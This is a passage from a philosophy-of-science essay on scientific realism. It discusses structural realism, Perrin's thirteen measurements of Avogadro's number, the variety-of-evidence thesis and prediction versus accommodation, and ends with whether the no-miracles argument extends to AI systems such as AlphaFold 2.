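Votsis and Schurz answer that the two theories share a structure that goes beyond the phenomena. In both, adding heat to a body increases an outward push inside it, which expands the body. The push is repulsion between caloric particles in one theory and pressure from moving molecules in the other. This is a fair comparison, though a pressure gauge can measure the push in a gas. They admit that melting ice is a less clear case, since Black had no independent evidence for his mechanism and his lasting achievement was to discover the regularity.

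Philosophers also dispute what the caloric theorists believed. Psillos cites passages to show that some of them, including Black, were not committed to a material fluid, while Stanford quotes Lavoisier saying that it is hard to conceive of thermal phenomena without one. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards for historical work are enough to settle who has read Black and Lavoisier correctly. Lyons regards the dispute as a distraction, since a scientist can doubt an assumption and still need it for a prediction, or firmly believe one that plays no part. That seems right, because a prediction's success depends on its premises and not on how sincerely anyone held them.

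Chang also objects that we can't infer that a claim is true from its survival. Psillos agrees that survival alone is not enough, but he argues that if a network of claims persists through several changes of theory and keeps producing successes, the best explanation is that most of the claims are roughly true. This is another inference to the best explanation, so it will persuade only people who already accept such inferences about unobservable things.

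### Fresnel's equations and structural realism

Each time a realist weakens a claim, less is left to believe. Vickers notes that even the weaker claim H* often contains more than the prediction needs, because its mathematics alone would be enough. This leads towards structural realism, the view that success supports a theory's mathematical structure but not its account of what things are. Poincaré defended a version of it in 1900, and Worrall revived it in 1989. Their main example is the fate of Fresnel's equations for reflected light.

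Suppose that light hits a pane of glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at a smaller angle t. The glass reflects some of the light. Let I be the amplitude of the incoming wave (how far it swings from zero), R the amplitude of the reflected wave, and X that of the wave inside the glass. Fresnel took these to be the distances that particles of aether move. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, he assumed that the aether just outside the glass moves together with the aether just inside:

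I + R = X

He also assumed that no energy is lost. If the aether is equally stiff in air and glass, this means that

(I² − R²) × cot i = X² × cot t

where the cotangent, cot, is the cosine divided by the sine. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (I − R) × cot i = X × cot t. If we then replace X with I + R and rearrange, we get

R/I = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

For ordinary glass and an angle i of 45°, t is about 28° and R/I is about −0.30. The minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light.

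In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the 1860s, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. The letters I, R and X now stand for the strength of an electric field instead of a distance. The first equation holds because the electric field along a surface is the same on both sides, and the second because the fields carry energy. Both equations and the result are unchanged. Maxwell still believed in an aether, but later physicists gave it up, along with its particles and stiffness, and kept the equations.

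Poincaré concluded that the equations express real relations between things whose nature we can't know. Physicists first called one of these things motion and later called it electric current, but he thought these names were only images that we substitute for the real objects. Pierre Duhem similarly thought that later theories keep the mathematical part of an old theory and discard its explanations.

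Their contemporary Ludwig Boltzmann replied that physicists had used assumptions about atoms to arrive at the equations, so they could not keep the equations and discard the atoms. By about 1910, experiments by Jean Perrin and others had convinced most physicists that atoms exist, and physicists have kept both ever since. Structural realism therefore seems too cautious about atoms, even if it is right about light.

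How much physicists discarded also depends partly on their choice of words. In *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, Myrvold (2019) asks what we would say now if physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether", and points out that dropping a word can hide continuity between theories. Physicists kept the word "atom", which once meant something indivisible, after they learned to split atoms. They could also have called the electromagnetic field the ether, and Psillos argues that "ether" referred to that field all along, because the field carries light.

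On Kitcher's subtler view, a word can refer to something on some occasions and to nothing on others. When Joseph Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" for the gas that had made his breathing feel light and easy, he was talking about oxygen. But when he relied on his theory to specify what he meant, the term referred to nothing, because there is no phlogiston. Stanford objects that, on this view, Priestley's words refer to something real only when his theory plays no part in determining what they refer to, so this kind of reference gives us no reason to trust current theories' descriptions of the things they refer to.

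Stanford also doubts that a surviving equation always describes the structure of the world. In the 1890s Francis Galton proposed that our two parents together contribute half of our hereditary material, our four grandparents a quarter, our great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. His equation survived because, under certain conditions, it correctly predicts averages for traits such as height in a population. But inheritance does not have the structure he described. In modern genetics, each parent passes on half of a child's genes, and earlier ancestors contribute only through the parents.

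### The Ramsey sentence and Newman's objection

Worrall originally explained structure by giving examples of shared equations. In later work he defined it using an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey's from 1929. We take a theory, replace every term for something unobservable with a variable, and claim only that something fits. If t₁ to tₙ are the theoretical terms and o₁ to oₘ are the observational ones, we can write the theory as T(t₁, …, tₙ; o₁, …, oₘ). Its Ramsey sentence is:

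∃u₁ … ∃uₙ T(u₁, …, uₙ; o₁, …, oₘ)

Suppose Ann falls ill on Monday, Ben on Tuesday, Cora on Wednesday and Dan on Thursday. A doctor's theory is that everyone who fell ill after Monday was infected by someone who fell ill the day before. We can't observe the infection itself, so the theory's Ramsey sentence is "There is a relation in which everyone who fell ill after Monday stands to someone who fell ill the day before." This sentence has the same observable consequences as the theory but leaves open what the relation is. It appeals to structural realists because doctors could later change their view of what infection is and still keep the sentence.

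The mathematician Max Newman had already found a problem with this kind of view in 1928. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so the pairs Ann–Ben, Ben–Cora and Cora–Dan form a relation that fits, even if the four have never met and each ate a bad oyster. The dates alone guarantee that the Ramsey sentence is true, so we learn nothing from it about the cause of the illness. If the doctor had added a fifth person, an unknown carrier who infected Ann, the Ramsey sentence would have required a fifth thing to exist, but the new relation would still have been only a set of pairs.

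If a theory is empirically adequate and the world contains enough things, its Ramsey sentence must be true. A structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes hardly more than van Fraassen does.

She can reply that only real relations count, such as causal ones. The revised sentence is then false if the oysters were to blame, as it should be. But she now claims to know that the relation is causal, which is more than knowing its structure. She also needs a way to tell real relations from artificial ones, as Oddie did to reject Miller's "Minnesotan" weather. Accepting these two commitments seems better than making a nearly empty claim. The resulting view is a cautious selective realism, on which we can know a little about what the relations are.

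Structural realism also affects the test that Vickers and Alai propose. If a theory's Ramsey sentence always gives the same predictions as the theory, the test seems to imply that nothing beyond the Ramsey sentence can ever be essential. Alai denies that it implies this, and Newman's objection gives realists a good reason to hope he is right.

### The charge of hindsight

A realist who asks today which parts of Fresnel's theory produced its success already knows that light consists of electromagnetic waves and that there is no aether, so she is unlikely to credit the aether. Stanford argued in 2006 that realists use current theories to identify both the parts of a past theory that produced its success and the parts that were true, so the two are bound to match.

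Psillos replies that we can study an old theory's successes without asking what replaced it. His example is the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and Newton's theory explains 531 arcseconds of this movement per century by the pull of the other planets. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) About 43 more remained unexplained. While developing general relativity, Einstein accepted the 531 and took Newton's law of attraction to be the source of that success, so he required his own theory to give Newton's law as a limiting case. The new theory also explained the remaining 43.

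This is a good answer to the objection that realists can identify which parts of a theory explain its success only after a new theory has replaced it. Astronomers had calculated the effects of the planets long before general relativity, so nobody needed the new theory to see that those calculations depended on the law of attraction. But the case was unusually easy because the law is a formula that astronomers had used repeatedly. Einstein also kept the formula only as an approximation, and nobody could have told from the success of Newton's calculations that gravity might not be a force.

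Stanford gives examples of leading scientists who asked at the time what their theories needed and wrongly concluded that nothing else would do. Maxwell ended his book on electricity by insisting that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some "medium or substance" on the way. The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that each kind of cell must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise the cells could not develop differently. We now know that nearly all the cells in a body contain the same genes and differ in which ones they use.

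Lyons partly defends Psillos here. Psillos's three conditions don't mention truth or current theories, so somebody could have applied them in Maxwell's time. But Lyons objects that Psillos never applies them to his own historical cases and sometimes treats survival as proof that a part was essential. Even if people could have applied the conditions at the time, they may still have got the wrong answer. Maxwell knew of no way for energy to cross space without a material medium, so if "available" means available at the time, the material aether would have passed condition 3.

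The newer test does better in principle. The claim that the aether vibrates includes the weaker claim that some medium vibrates, which is enough for the predictions, so the aether was not essential. Alai points out, however, that Fresnel and Maxwell would have seen no difference between the two claims, because they assumed that every medium is material or that every wave consists of moving particles. Vickers thinks Bohr could have noticed that his predictions needed only the electron's energies, not its orbits. Alai agrees about Bohr but thinks such insight will often be impossible. For example, the astronomers who predicted Neptune had no idea that anything other than a force could keep the planets in their orbits.

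Recent critics have also looked for cases where the test of Vickers and Alai fails even with hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two critics who argued in 2021 that the test can't protect realism in certain cases. Florian Boge uses examples from nuclear physics and psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Dana Tulodziecki uses the nineteenth-century theory that bad air, or miasma, causes disease.

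Alai predicts that nobody will ever find two incompatible hypotheses that are both essential to the same risky novel prediction. Nuclear physics could be a particular problem for him because, as Boge had already pointed out, some of its successful models contradict one another. If two such models made the same novel prediction, Alai would have to find a weaker claim that they share and that is enough to derive it.

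For miasma, a weaker claim is easier to find. William Farr reported in 1852 that cholera had killed fewer Londoners the higher they lived above the Thames. He blamed bad air near the river. His figures fit the weaker claim that something in the low-lying districts made people ill, which is true because many people there drank contaminated water. But that claim doesn't mention air, so a doctor who believed only it would not have known whether to open the windows or boil the water.

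### Judging a current theory

None of these tests reliably identifies the trustworthy parts of a current theory in advance. Alai admits that we can never be certain a hypothesis is essential, even long afterwards, because someone may later find a weaker one that would have been enough. If we could be certain, we would already know which parts of today's physics will last.

Alai thinks realists do not need such a test, because if a theory makes a risky novel prediction that comes true, we can conclude that it contains some truth and leave scientists to find out where. Vickers likewise argues that realists can answer the historical challenge by showing that particular false assumptions did not deserve belief, without saying which assumptions did. These arguments may be enough to answer Laudan, but they do not help anyone decide what to believe now. Stanford points out that even Aristotle's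 physics contained some truth.

We can still use the test to find claims that a theory's success does not support. A physicist can remove an assumption from a derivation and see whether the prediction still follows, much as researchers can switch off part of a neural network and see whether its output changes. If the prediction still follows, then its success is not evidence for the assumption. For general relativity, the test would probably show much stronger support for the equations for the motion of planets and light than for any particular view of what spacetime is.

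But this method works only if we think of the right thing to remove. In Drude's theory of metals, two errors cancelled, and the prediction needed only the weaker claim that the electrons' squared speed times their heat capacity has about the value he gave. Anyone in 1900 could have seen from the formula that only the product mattered, but nobody then had a reason to accept the product while doubting both of the numbers Drude had multiplied to get it.

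## When success across many applications is stronger evidence

Drude's theory of metals gave nearly the right ratio of heat conduction to electrical conduction for copper, silver, gold and other metals. The same two errors cancelled in all of them, so physicists learned almost nothing new from testing each further metal. They would have learned much more from testing what the theory implies about how much heat the electrons in a metal absorb as it warms up. The theory was wrong about that by a factor of about a hundred, because no second error cancelled the first.

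In 1840 William Whewell used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases in which a theory devised for one class of facts also explains another class that had seemed unrelated. Gravity was one of his main examples. A stone near the ground accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so a force that falls off as the square of the distance should accelerate it 3,600 times less, at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of the Moon's orbit give the same figure. Newton's law also accounts for the tides and for a slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later turned out to be false.

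### Thirteen measurements of one number

The best-known example of unrelated methods agreeing is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in two grams of hydrogen. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen measurements of it, which ranged from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

| What scientists measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
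| How grains in water spread out by height | 6.83 |
| How far grains in water wander | 6.88 |
| Light scattered by a fluid that is close to boiling under high pressure | 7.5 |
| Light from a hot furnace | 6.4 |
| Helium produced by radioactivity | 6.4 |

For the second of these, Perrin put tiny grains of resin in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. The grains thin out with height, as air does. He assumed that they behave like very large molecules, in which case

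N = RT ln(n₁/n₂) / (mgh)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of grains at two levels a height h apart, m is a grain's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant.

The helium method uses neither water nor grains. A gram of pure radium emits about 34 billion particles a second, each of which becomes a helium atom. In a year this produces about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms, which fill 0.039 cubic centimetres. Avogadro's number of atoms fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so Avogadro's number is about 6.2 × 10²³. Marie Curie and André Debierne got 6.5 × 10²³ with polonium.

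Realists ask how such different procedures could agree if there were no molecules to count. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* calls this the "blunt rationale" and criticizes philosophers who cite Perrin for often saying little more. The argument persuaded many people at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher André Lalande, who wrote in 1913 that Perrin's "precise and concordant measures" had given an old philosophical question a positive answer.

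Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, reads the episode differently. He thinks the atomic theory's real problem in the nineteenth century was that it contained quantities nobody could measure. Chemists knew, for example, that water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. That ratio fits a molecule with one atom of each, if an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but it also fits a molecule with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, if the oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Avogadro's assumption that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules helped settle such ratios, but it did not give the weight of any single atom.

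Perrin supplied the missing value of Avogadro's number. Van Fraassen takes two requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl: scientists must be able to measure every important quantity in a theory, and different ways of measuring it must give the same value. Van Fraassen thinks Perrin showed that the atomic theory could meet both, and he counts this as an empirical success, not a proof that molecules exist. Perrin's calculations assumed from the start that molecules exist. They also treated molecules as hard elastic balls, which other research had already shown to be wrong. Perrin pointed out that combining two of the methods eliminates Avogadro's number. The resulting equation uses the brightness of a furnace to predict how fast grains spread through water, without any reference to molecules.

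As van Fraassen says, thirteen agreeing numbers do not show that molecules are hard balls, but measurements that assume a theory can still disagree. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, and his results seemed incompatible with Avogadro's assumption. By 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science. So the later agreement is evidence, but the two sides differ over whether it supports belief in molecules or only in the observable connections, and a fourteenth measurement would not settle that. Miyake and Smith (2023), in *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy*, suggest looking at a later period, because physicists first obtained stable measurements of the properties of molecules after the late 1920s.

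The thirteen methods were also not fully independent. Four of them used Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, and gave values between 6.5 and 6.9, all too high. Albert Einstein noticed that Perrin's grains gave a higher value than Max Planck had calculated from the light of hot bodies. He suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of the grains and asked him to check. Such a mistake would not have affected the helium measurement, but it would have affected every result that depended on the size of those grains, so agreement among those results could not have revealed it.

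### The arithmetic of linked successes

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 theories, or 2%, are true. A true theory passes each test with probability 0.9, and a false one passes the first test with probability 0.1. In one version, the tests are independent, so a false theory has the same 0.1 chance on every test. In the other, the tests are linked, so a false theory that passes the first test passes each later one with probability 0.8, because whatever got it through the first test also helps with the rest.

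| Tests passed | True theories left | False theories left, independent tests | Probability of truth | False theories left, linked tests | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 4,900 | 0.16 | 4,900 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 810 | 490 | 0.62 | 3,920 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 729 | 49 | 0.94 | 3,136 | 0.19 |

Ten linked successes raise the probability of truth to only about 0.35. It takes sixteen to raise it above one half, but only two if the successes are independent. The strength of the evidence depends on how many independent ways of being wrong the applications rule out, and the number of applications can be a poor guide to this. For example, copper and silver are two applications of Drude's theory, but neither rules out the possibility that two errors cancel.

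To estimate the figure of 0.8, we need some idea of why a false theory might have passed the first test. We can't get the figure from the theory's record of success. If a false theory is empirically adequate, the figure is 1, which is why breadth of success does not settle the dispute between van Fraassen and the realists.

### When variety does not help

Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer and an unreliable one gives random answers.

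Suppose a rock has a 50% chance of being radioactive, and a shop sells second-hand radiation detectors. Only one in five works. The others beep at random in 20% of trials, whether or not the rock is radioactive. If we buy one detector, test the rock twice and hear two beeps, the probability that the rock is radioactive is about 0.88. If we buy two detectors and each beeps once, it is about 0.84. Two beeps from the same detector are stronger evidence here because a broken detector rarely beeps twice in a row, so the beeps also suggest that the detector works. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, this happens whenever more than half of all instruments are unreliable and would give a negative answer. In this example, the share is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

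François Claveau replied in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) that unreliable instruments are better treated as biased, giving the same answer every time. Suppose one in five broken detectors beeps constantly and the rest never beep. Two beeps from one detector then give a probability of only about 0.69, while a beep from each of two detectors still gives 0.84. In Claveau's model, two fully independent instruments always do better than one, but he found new exceptions when instruments were partly independent, for example because they shared a component. Landes (2020) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these exceptions disappear with a better measure.

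Varying what we test can also backfire. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives an example that we can restate with a disease that has two symptoms. Each symptom occurs in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it, and a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease. One laboratory tests for both symptoms, and it has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of always reporting a positive result and a 67% chance of always reporting a negative one.

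A positive result for one symptom raises the probability of the disease to 0.79, and a second positive result on the same test leaves it there. But a positive result for the other symptom lowers it to 0.67, because even ill people seldom have both symptoms, so two positive results suggest that the laboratory is biased. Testing one consequence twice supports the hypothesis more strongly than testing two consequences in 28% of the model's possible combinations of numbers when both reports come from one source, and in 18% when the sources are independent. These percentages don't measure how often variety fails in practice. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

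In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes find further exceptions when good sources sometimes make mistakes and biased ones still respond somewhat to the truth. They have in mind drug trials whose sponsors want a positive result.

This is consistent with the arithmetic above. A second detector protects us against a fault in the first, and a second beep from the same detector protects us against random beeping. Which is more useful depends on which mistake is more likely.

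### Prediction and accommodation

Whewell also thought that a theory gains more support from predicting facts than from explaining facts its inventor already knew. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He thought successful predictions mainly impress people who know little about science. In Mill's favour, the logical relation between a theory and a fact is the same whichever came first.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, use definitions that Roger White proposed in 2003. A theory that entails correct data accommodates the data if somebody constructed it to entail them, and predicts them if nobody did, so a theory can predict something that people have known for centuries. Imre Lakatos had earlier proposed that a fact is novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. By that standard, Mercury's unexplained precession of 43 arcseconds per century was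 not a novel success for general relativity, because astronomers had known about it since the nineteenth century. Elie Zahar's 1973 proposal, which is closer to White's, lets it count if Einstein did not build the theory to fit it.

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober used overfitting to explain why the way somebody invented a theory should affect how much we believe it. Overfitting means fitting a theory to the accidental errors in the data as well as to the real pattern. Musgrave's scientist drew the line P = 7Q + 3 through her measurements at Q = 0 and Q = 1. Suppose this is the true law, and she then measures P at Q = 2, where a small error gives her 17.5 instead of 17. Her line now misses one point slightly, while the curve P = 3 + 6.75Q + 0.25Q² goes through all three points exactly. But at Q = 10 the curve gives 95.5, and the true value is 73.

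A scientist who fits a theory to known data may have overfitted them, and a successful prediction is evidence that she did not. This is why prediction usually counts for more. If we can see the formula and the data, we can check for overfitting ourselves, and then it matters much less whether she knew the data before she made the theory.

A scientist who adjusts a theory to fit a fact discards the versions that don't fit, so even a false theory will almost always end up fitting. The fit is therefore weak evidence for the theory. It is stronger evidence if the theory left little room for adjustment. An astronomer who could give each planet its own set of circles could accommodate many observations, but needed new numbers for each planet. Newton used one law for all the planets, so its fit to known orbits was stronger evidence, even where he had predicted nothing.

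### What the breadth of Newton's mechanics showed

Whewell's other main example of consilience was the wave theory of light, which then included the aether. Physicists have since given up both the aether and Newton's account of gravity, so consilience does not guarantee truth.

Newton's successes ruled out many ways his theory could have been wrong. A planet's orbit depends on how strongly the Sun pulls it. The tides depend on how much more strongly the Moon and the Sun pull the near side of the Earth than the far side, and this difference falls off as the cube of the distance. The Sun pulls the Earth about 180 times as hard as the Moon does, but its effect on the tides is less than half the Moon's. A rule fitted only to the orbits could easily have got this wrong. Newton also swung pendulums filled with gold, glass, salt and wheat and found no difference in how gravity affected them. These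 results made it very unlikely that gravity acts only between heavenly bodies, depends on what things are made of, or falls off at a noticeably different rate. Physicists still accept all of this as an excellent approximation.

The tests all assumed Newton's laws, so they may not have been independent. Van Fraassen describes George Atwood's machine, in which two masses, M and m, hang from a string over a pulley. If we assume Newton's laws, the masses accelerate at g(M − m)/(M + m), and we can calculate their ratio by timing them. Without that assumption, we can't. Bovens and Hartmann found that when an instrument depends on a theory related to the hypothesis, a positive result may support the hypothesis more or less than it otherwise would. It tends to give more support if the hypothesis was improbable to begin with. The failure with Mercury's orbit shows that assuming Newton's laws did not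 guarantee success.

The bigger problem was that nearly all the tests took place under conditions where Newton's theory and relativity give almost the same results. The Earth orbits the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. The differences between the theories depend on the square of that ratio, which is one in a hundred million. Even Mercury's discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century is only a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or about one part in 12 million. If Newton's theory was wrong in the way that relativity implies, its success with the planets made its success with the tides almost certain. In the earlier illustration's terms, the chance of passing each later test was close to 1, so a hundred more such successes would have done very little to rule out that error.

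A single test under different conditions could provide much stronger evidence. Radium and its decay products give off some electrons at more than nine-tenths of the speed of light. At nine-tenths, an electron's energy of motion is about 3.2 times what Newton's formula, ½mv², gives, a difference large enough to detect without a precise instrument.

A physicist in 1850 could have listed the conditions shared by all successful applications of Newton's mechanics. For example, everything in them moved at less than 1% of the speed of light, and nothing was as small as a single atom. But the list would have been long, and she could not have learned from the successes alone which conditions mattered.

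## A no-miracles argument for AI models

A biologist who uses AlphaFold 2 has no list of laws to examine, whereas the physicist of 1850 could read Newton's laws in a textbook and ask which of them her successes supported. AlphaFold 2 is an AI system from the company DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the way the chain folds largely determines what the protein can do. CASP, a competition held every two years, compares such predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone (its main chain), while the runner-up had 2.8. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

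Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the success of machine learning. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) suggested that this success might bring "the triumph of anti-realism over realism", because networks predict well without any theory of what exists. In 2024, Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argued that anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for scientific theories should accept a similar argument for successful AI systems. Their case depends on identifying something in a network that could be approximately true.

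### Accuracy in place of truth

Rowbottom and his colleagues replace approximate truth with representational accuracy. A map of Egypt is not a sentence, so it is neither true nor false, but it is accurate if the Nile runs where the map puts it. They treat truth as a special case of accuracy, since a true sentence also represents things as they are. Many philosophers already talk about science this way because they think of a theory as a collection of models rather than a list of sentences, and a realist who agrees with them gives up nothing by replacing truth with accuracy.

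How accurate a model is depends on what we take it to represent. The formula for an ideal pendulum, T = 2π√(L/g), gives the time T of one full swing from the pendulum's length L and the strength of gravity g. It leaves out friction and the mechanism that keeps the pendulum moving, so it represents a grandfather clock poorly, but it represents very well how a pendulum's length affects the time of its swing. We can usually ask a scientist what her model is meant to represent. It may be hard to find out what a neural network represents, because training adjusts its weights only to make the output right.

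Rowbottom and his colleagues also apply the notion of accuracy to everything that goes into a prediction, not just to a central law. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who predicted Neptune, used Newton's laws, observations of Uranus, a model that treated planets as points, and many mathematical approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode law to guess how far away the new planet was, and the guess was badly wrong. On their view, his success supports the accuracy of the combination as a whole, even though one part was faulty. This view is easy to apply to networks because it doesn't require anyone to identify their parts. But it also means that even a sound no-miracles argument would not tell us which parts of a network to trust, a question that selective realists already find hard to answer for theories.

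### Whether representation needs a user

Some philosophers deny that a network can represent anything by itself. Ronald Giere held that a scientific model represents something only because people intend it to. Any two things are similar in some respects, so somebody has to say which similarities matter. Unlike representation, similarity also runs in both directions. A woman resembles her portrait, but she doesn't represent it. Florian Boge thinks that without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best metaphorical.

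Rowbottom and his colleagues reply that a representation has to be about something, but that this does not require anyone's intentions. They give the example of cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Neuroscientists say these cells represent places, although nobody intended them to. Philosophers of mind have several theories of why. The place may cause the activity, the pattern of activity may match the layout of the surroundings, or the cells may have the function of guiding the rat around. Rowbottom and his colleagues don't choose between these theories, because they think all of them allow a network like AlphaFold 2 to contain representations.

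This reply should satisfy most realists, who tend to believe successful psychological theories, including their claims about representations. A constructive empiricist can use the same theories without believing that brains contain representations, and so need not believe that networks do either.

There are also practical tests, which do not depend on any theory of the mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three of them from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The tests apply to a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Suppose we think that some activations in an image network represent the presence of a dog. Then:

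1. We should be able to tell from the activations whether the photograph contains a dog.
2. The network should do worse at its task if we erase this information.
3. We should be able to make the network treat a photograph of an empty garden as one of a dog, by copying in activations from a photograph that has a dog in it.

The last test is there because anything that can represent the world correctly must also be able to misrepresent it.

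In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) have since retreated to the weaker conclusion that success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", things that would be representations if they were also about something. A crack in a rock might happen to match a stretch of coast so well that a sailor could steer by it. The crack isn't about the coast, but it has the other features of a good chart. Their main example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather.

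The weaker conclusion is easier to defend and, as they point out, compatible with anti-realism. But that compatibility makes it less useful to the realist. If van Fraassen can agree that GraphCast contains something that matches the weather, then GraphCast's success is no argument against him.

### World models and trivial cases

A conclusion this weak might also be trivially true of every successful network. Whenever a forecast is right, the network's output matches the weather, so if matching were enough, success would guarantee a quasi-representation by definition. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this charge. Another response is to specify what has to match what. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) do this for the term "world model" in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They define it as a simplified image, inside the network, of the process that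 produced the data, which preserves some of that process's structure.

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera takes a picture of the living room, and a network turns the picture into instructions for the motors. Suppose we want to know whether the network contains a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. We can mark the position ourselves by looking at the room. We can also let the camera take its picture, run the first half of the network, and try to work out the position from the activations at that point. The network contains the floor plan if both methods give the same answer. In symbols, for every state w of the room,

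φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ maps the room directly to the marked floor plan, α is the camera, f₁ is the first half of the network, and g reads the position from the activations. Since real networks make mistakes, the two sides need to agree only to a good approximation.

Without restrictions on g, nearly any network would pass, because a complicated enough g could find the robot in the camera picture by itself. Li and colleagues therefore require g to be simple. Researchers often use a weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe.

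Even if g is simple, the world model may already have been in the data. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. Counts of which words appear near each other in ordinary text, for example, already contain a rough map of relations such as the one between countries and their capitals. The mathematician Floris Takens proved a related result for systems that change over time. If a system has n changing quantities and we record a single number from it at regular intervals, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings contain a faithful image of the system's whole state. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. A network that predicts the next reading might therefore seem to have discovered the pendulum's speed when that information was already in its input.

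The task can also make a world model trivial. If researchers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, the network will unsurprisingly contain information about the reviewers' feelings. OpenAI researchers had a more interesting result when they found this information in a network they had trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron's activation showed whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at another, it wrote positive ones. The information therefore affected the output, which Li and colleagues also require before they say that a network uses a world model.

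AlphaFold 2's output is itself a model of the protein's shape. If "AlphaFold 2 accurately represents proteins" means only that these outputs are accurate, it restates the success and can't explain it. The no-miracles argument needs a claim about the calculations that produce the outputs, for example that they capture how amino acids in one part of the chain constrain those in another.

Li and colleagues do not infer a world model from success alone. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves in a table, and they see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Tables work only for small tasks. Twenty kinds of amino acid can form about 10¹³⁰ chains of length 100, so no table could list them all. But ruling out a table does not show that a network has an accurate model. The network might do well on most new proteins just by treating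 them like the most similar ones in its training data.

### Doubts about a network's inner parts

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, agrees that a trained network represents its target, since its inputs and outputs stand for measurements of real things, but thinks we should treat it as a highly idealised model. In a simple statistical formula for crop yield, one number might give the effect of rain and another the effect of fertiliser. By contrast, physicists have modelled flowing liquids with points on a grid. The overall flow comes out roughly right, but it would be a mistake to infer the structure of real liquids from the grid. Duede sees no general reason to think the inner parts of a network are more like the numbers in the crop formula than like the grid.

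Duede objects that a common account of neural networks assumes what it should prove. In this account, a network's first layers represent simple features, such as edges, and later layers combine these into wheels or faces. Each layer does transform the numbers from the layer before, but it doesn't follow that the numbers stand for anything in the world. Researchers have also found many networks that rely on shortcuts. For example, a network might recognise eagles by the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs.

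Duede's claim is compatible with finding that particular parts of particular networks represent something, as the neuron for reviewers' feelings seems to. Duede denies that we should presume this about networks in general. The no-miracles argument is supposed to justify that presumption for successful networks, so the two sides disagree about how much we can infer from a network's success.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval looks instead at how scientists use networks. Scientists reason about the parts of a traditional model to work out what they imply about the world, but they usually just believe a network's output. Most networks do not represent their targets if representation requires parts that people can interpret. They do if it requires only that people draw conclusions about the target from the model, but that notion of representation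 is so broad that it is nearly empty. Emily Sullivan, whom Kieval criticises, thinks that networks represent their targets in the way that simplified toy models do.

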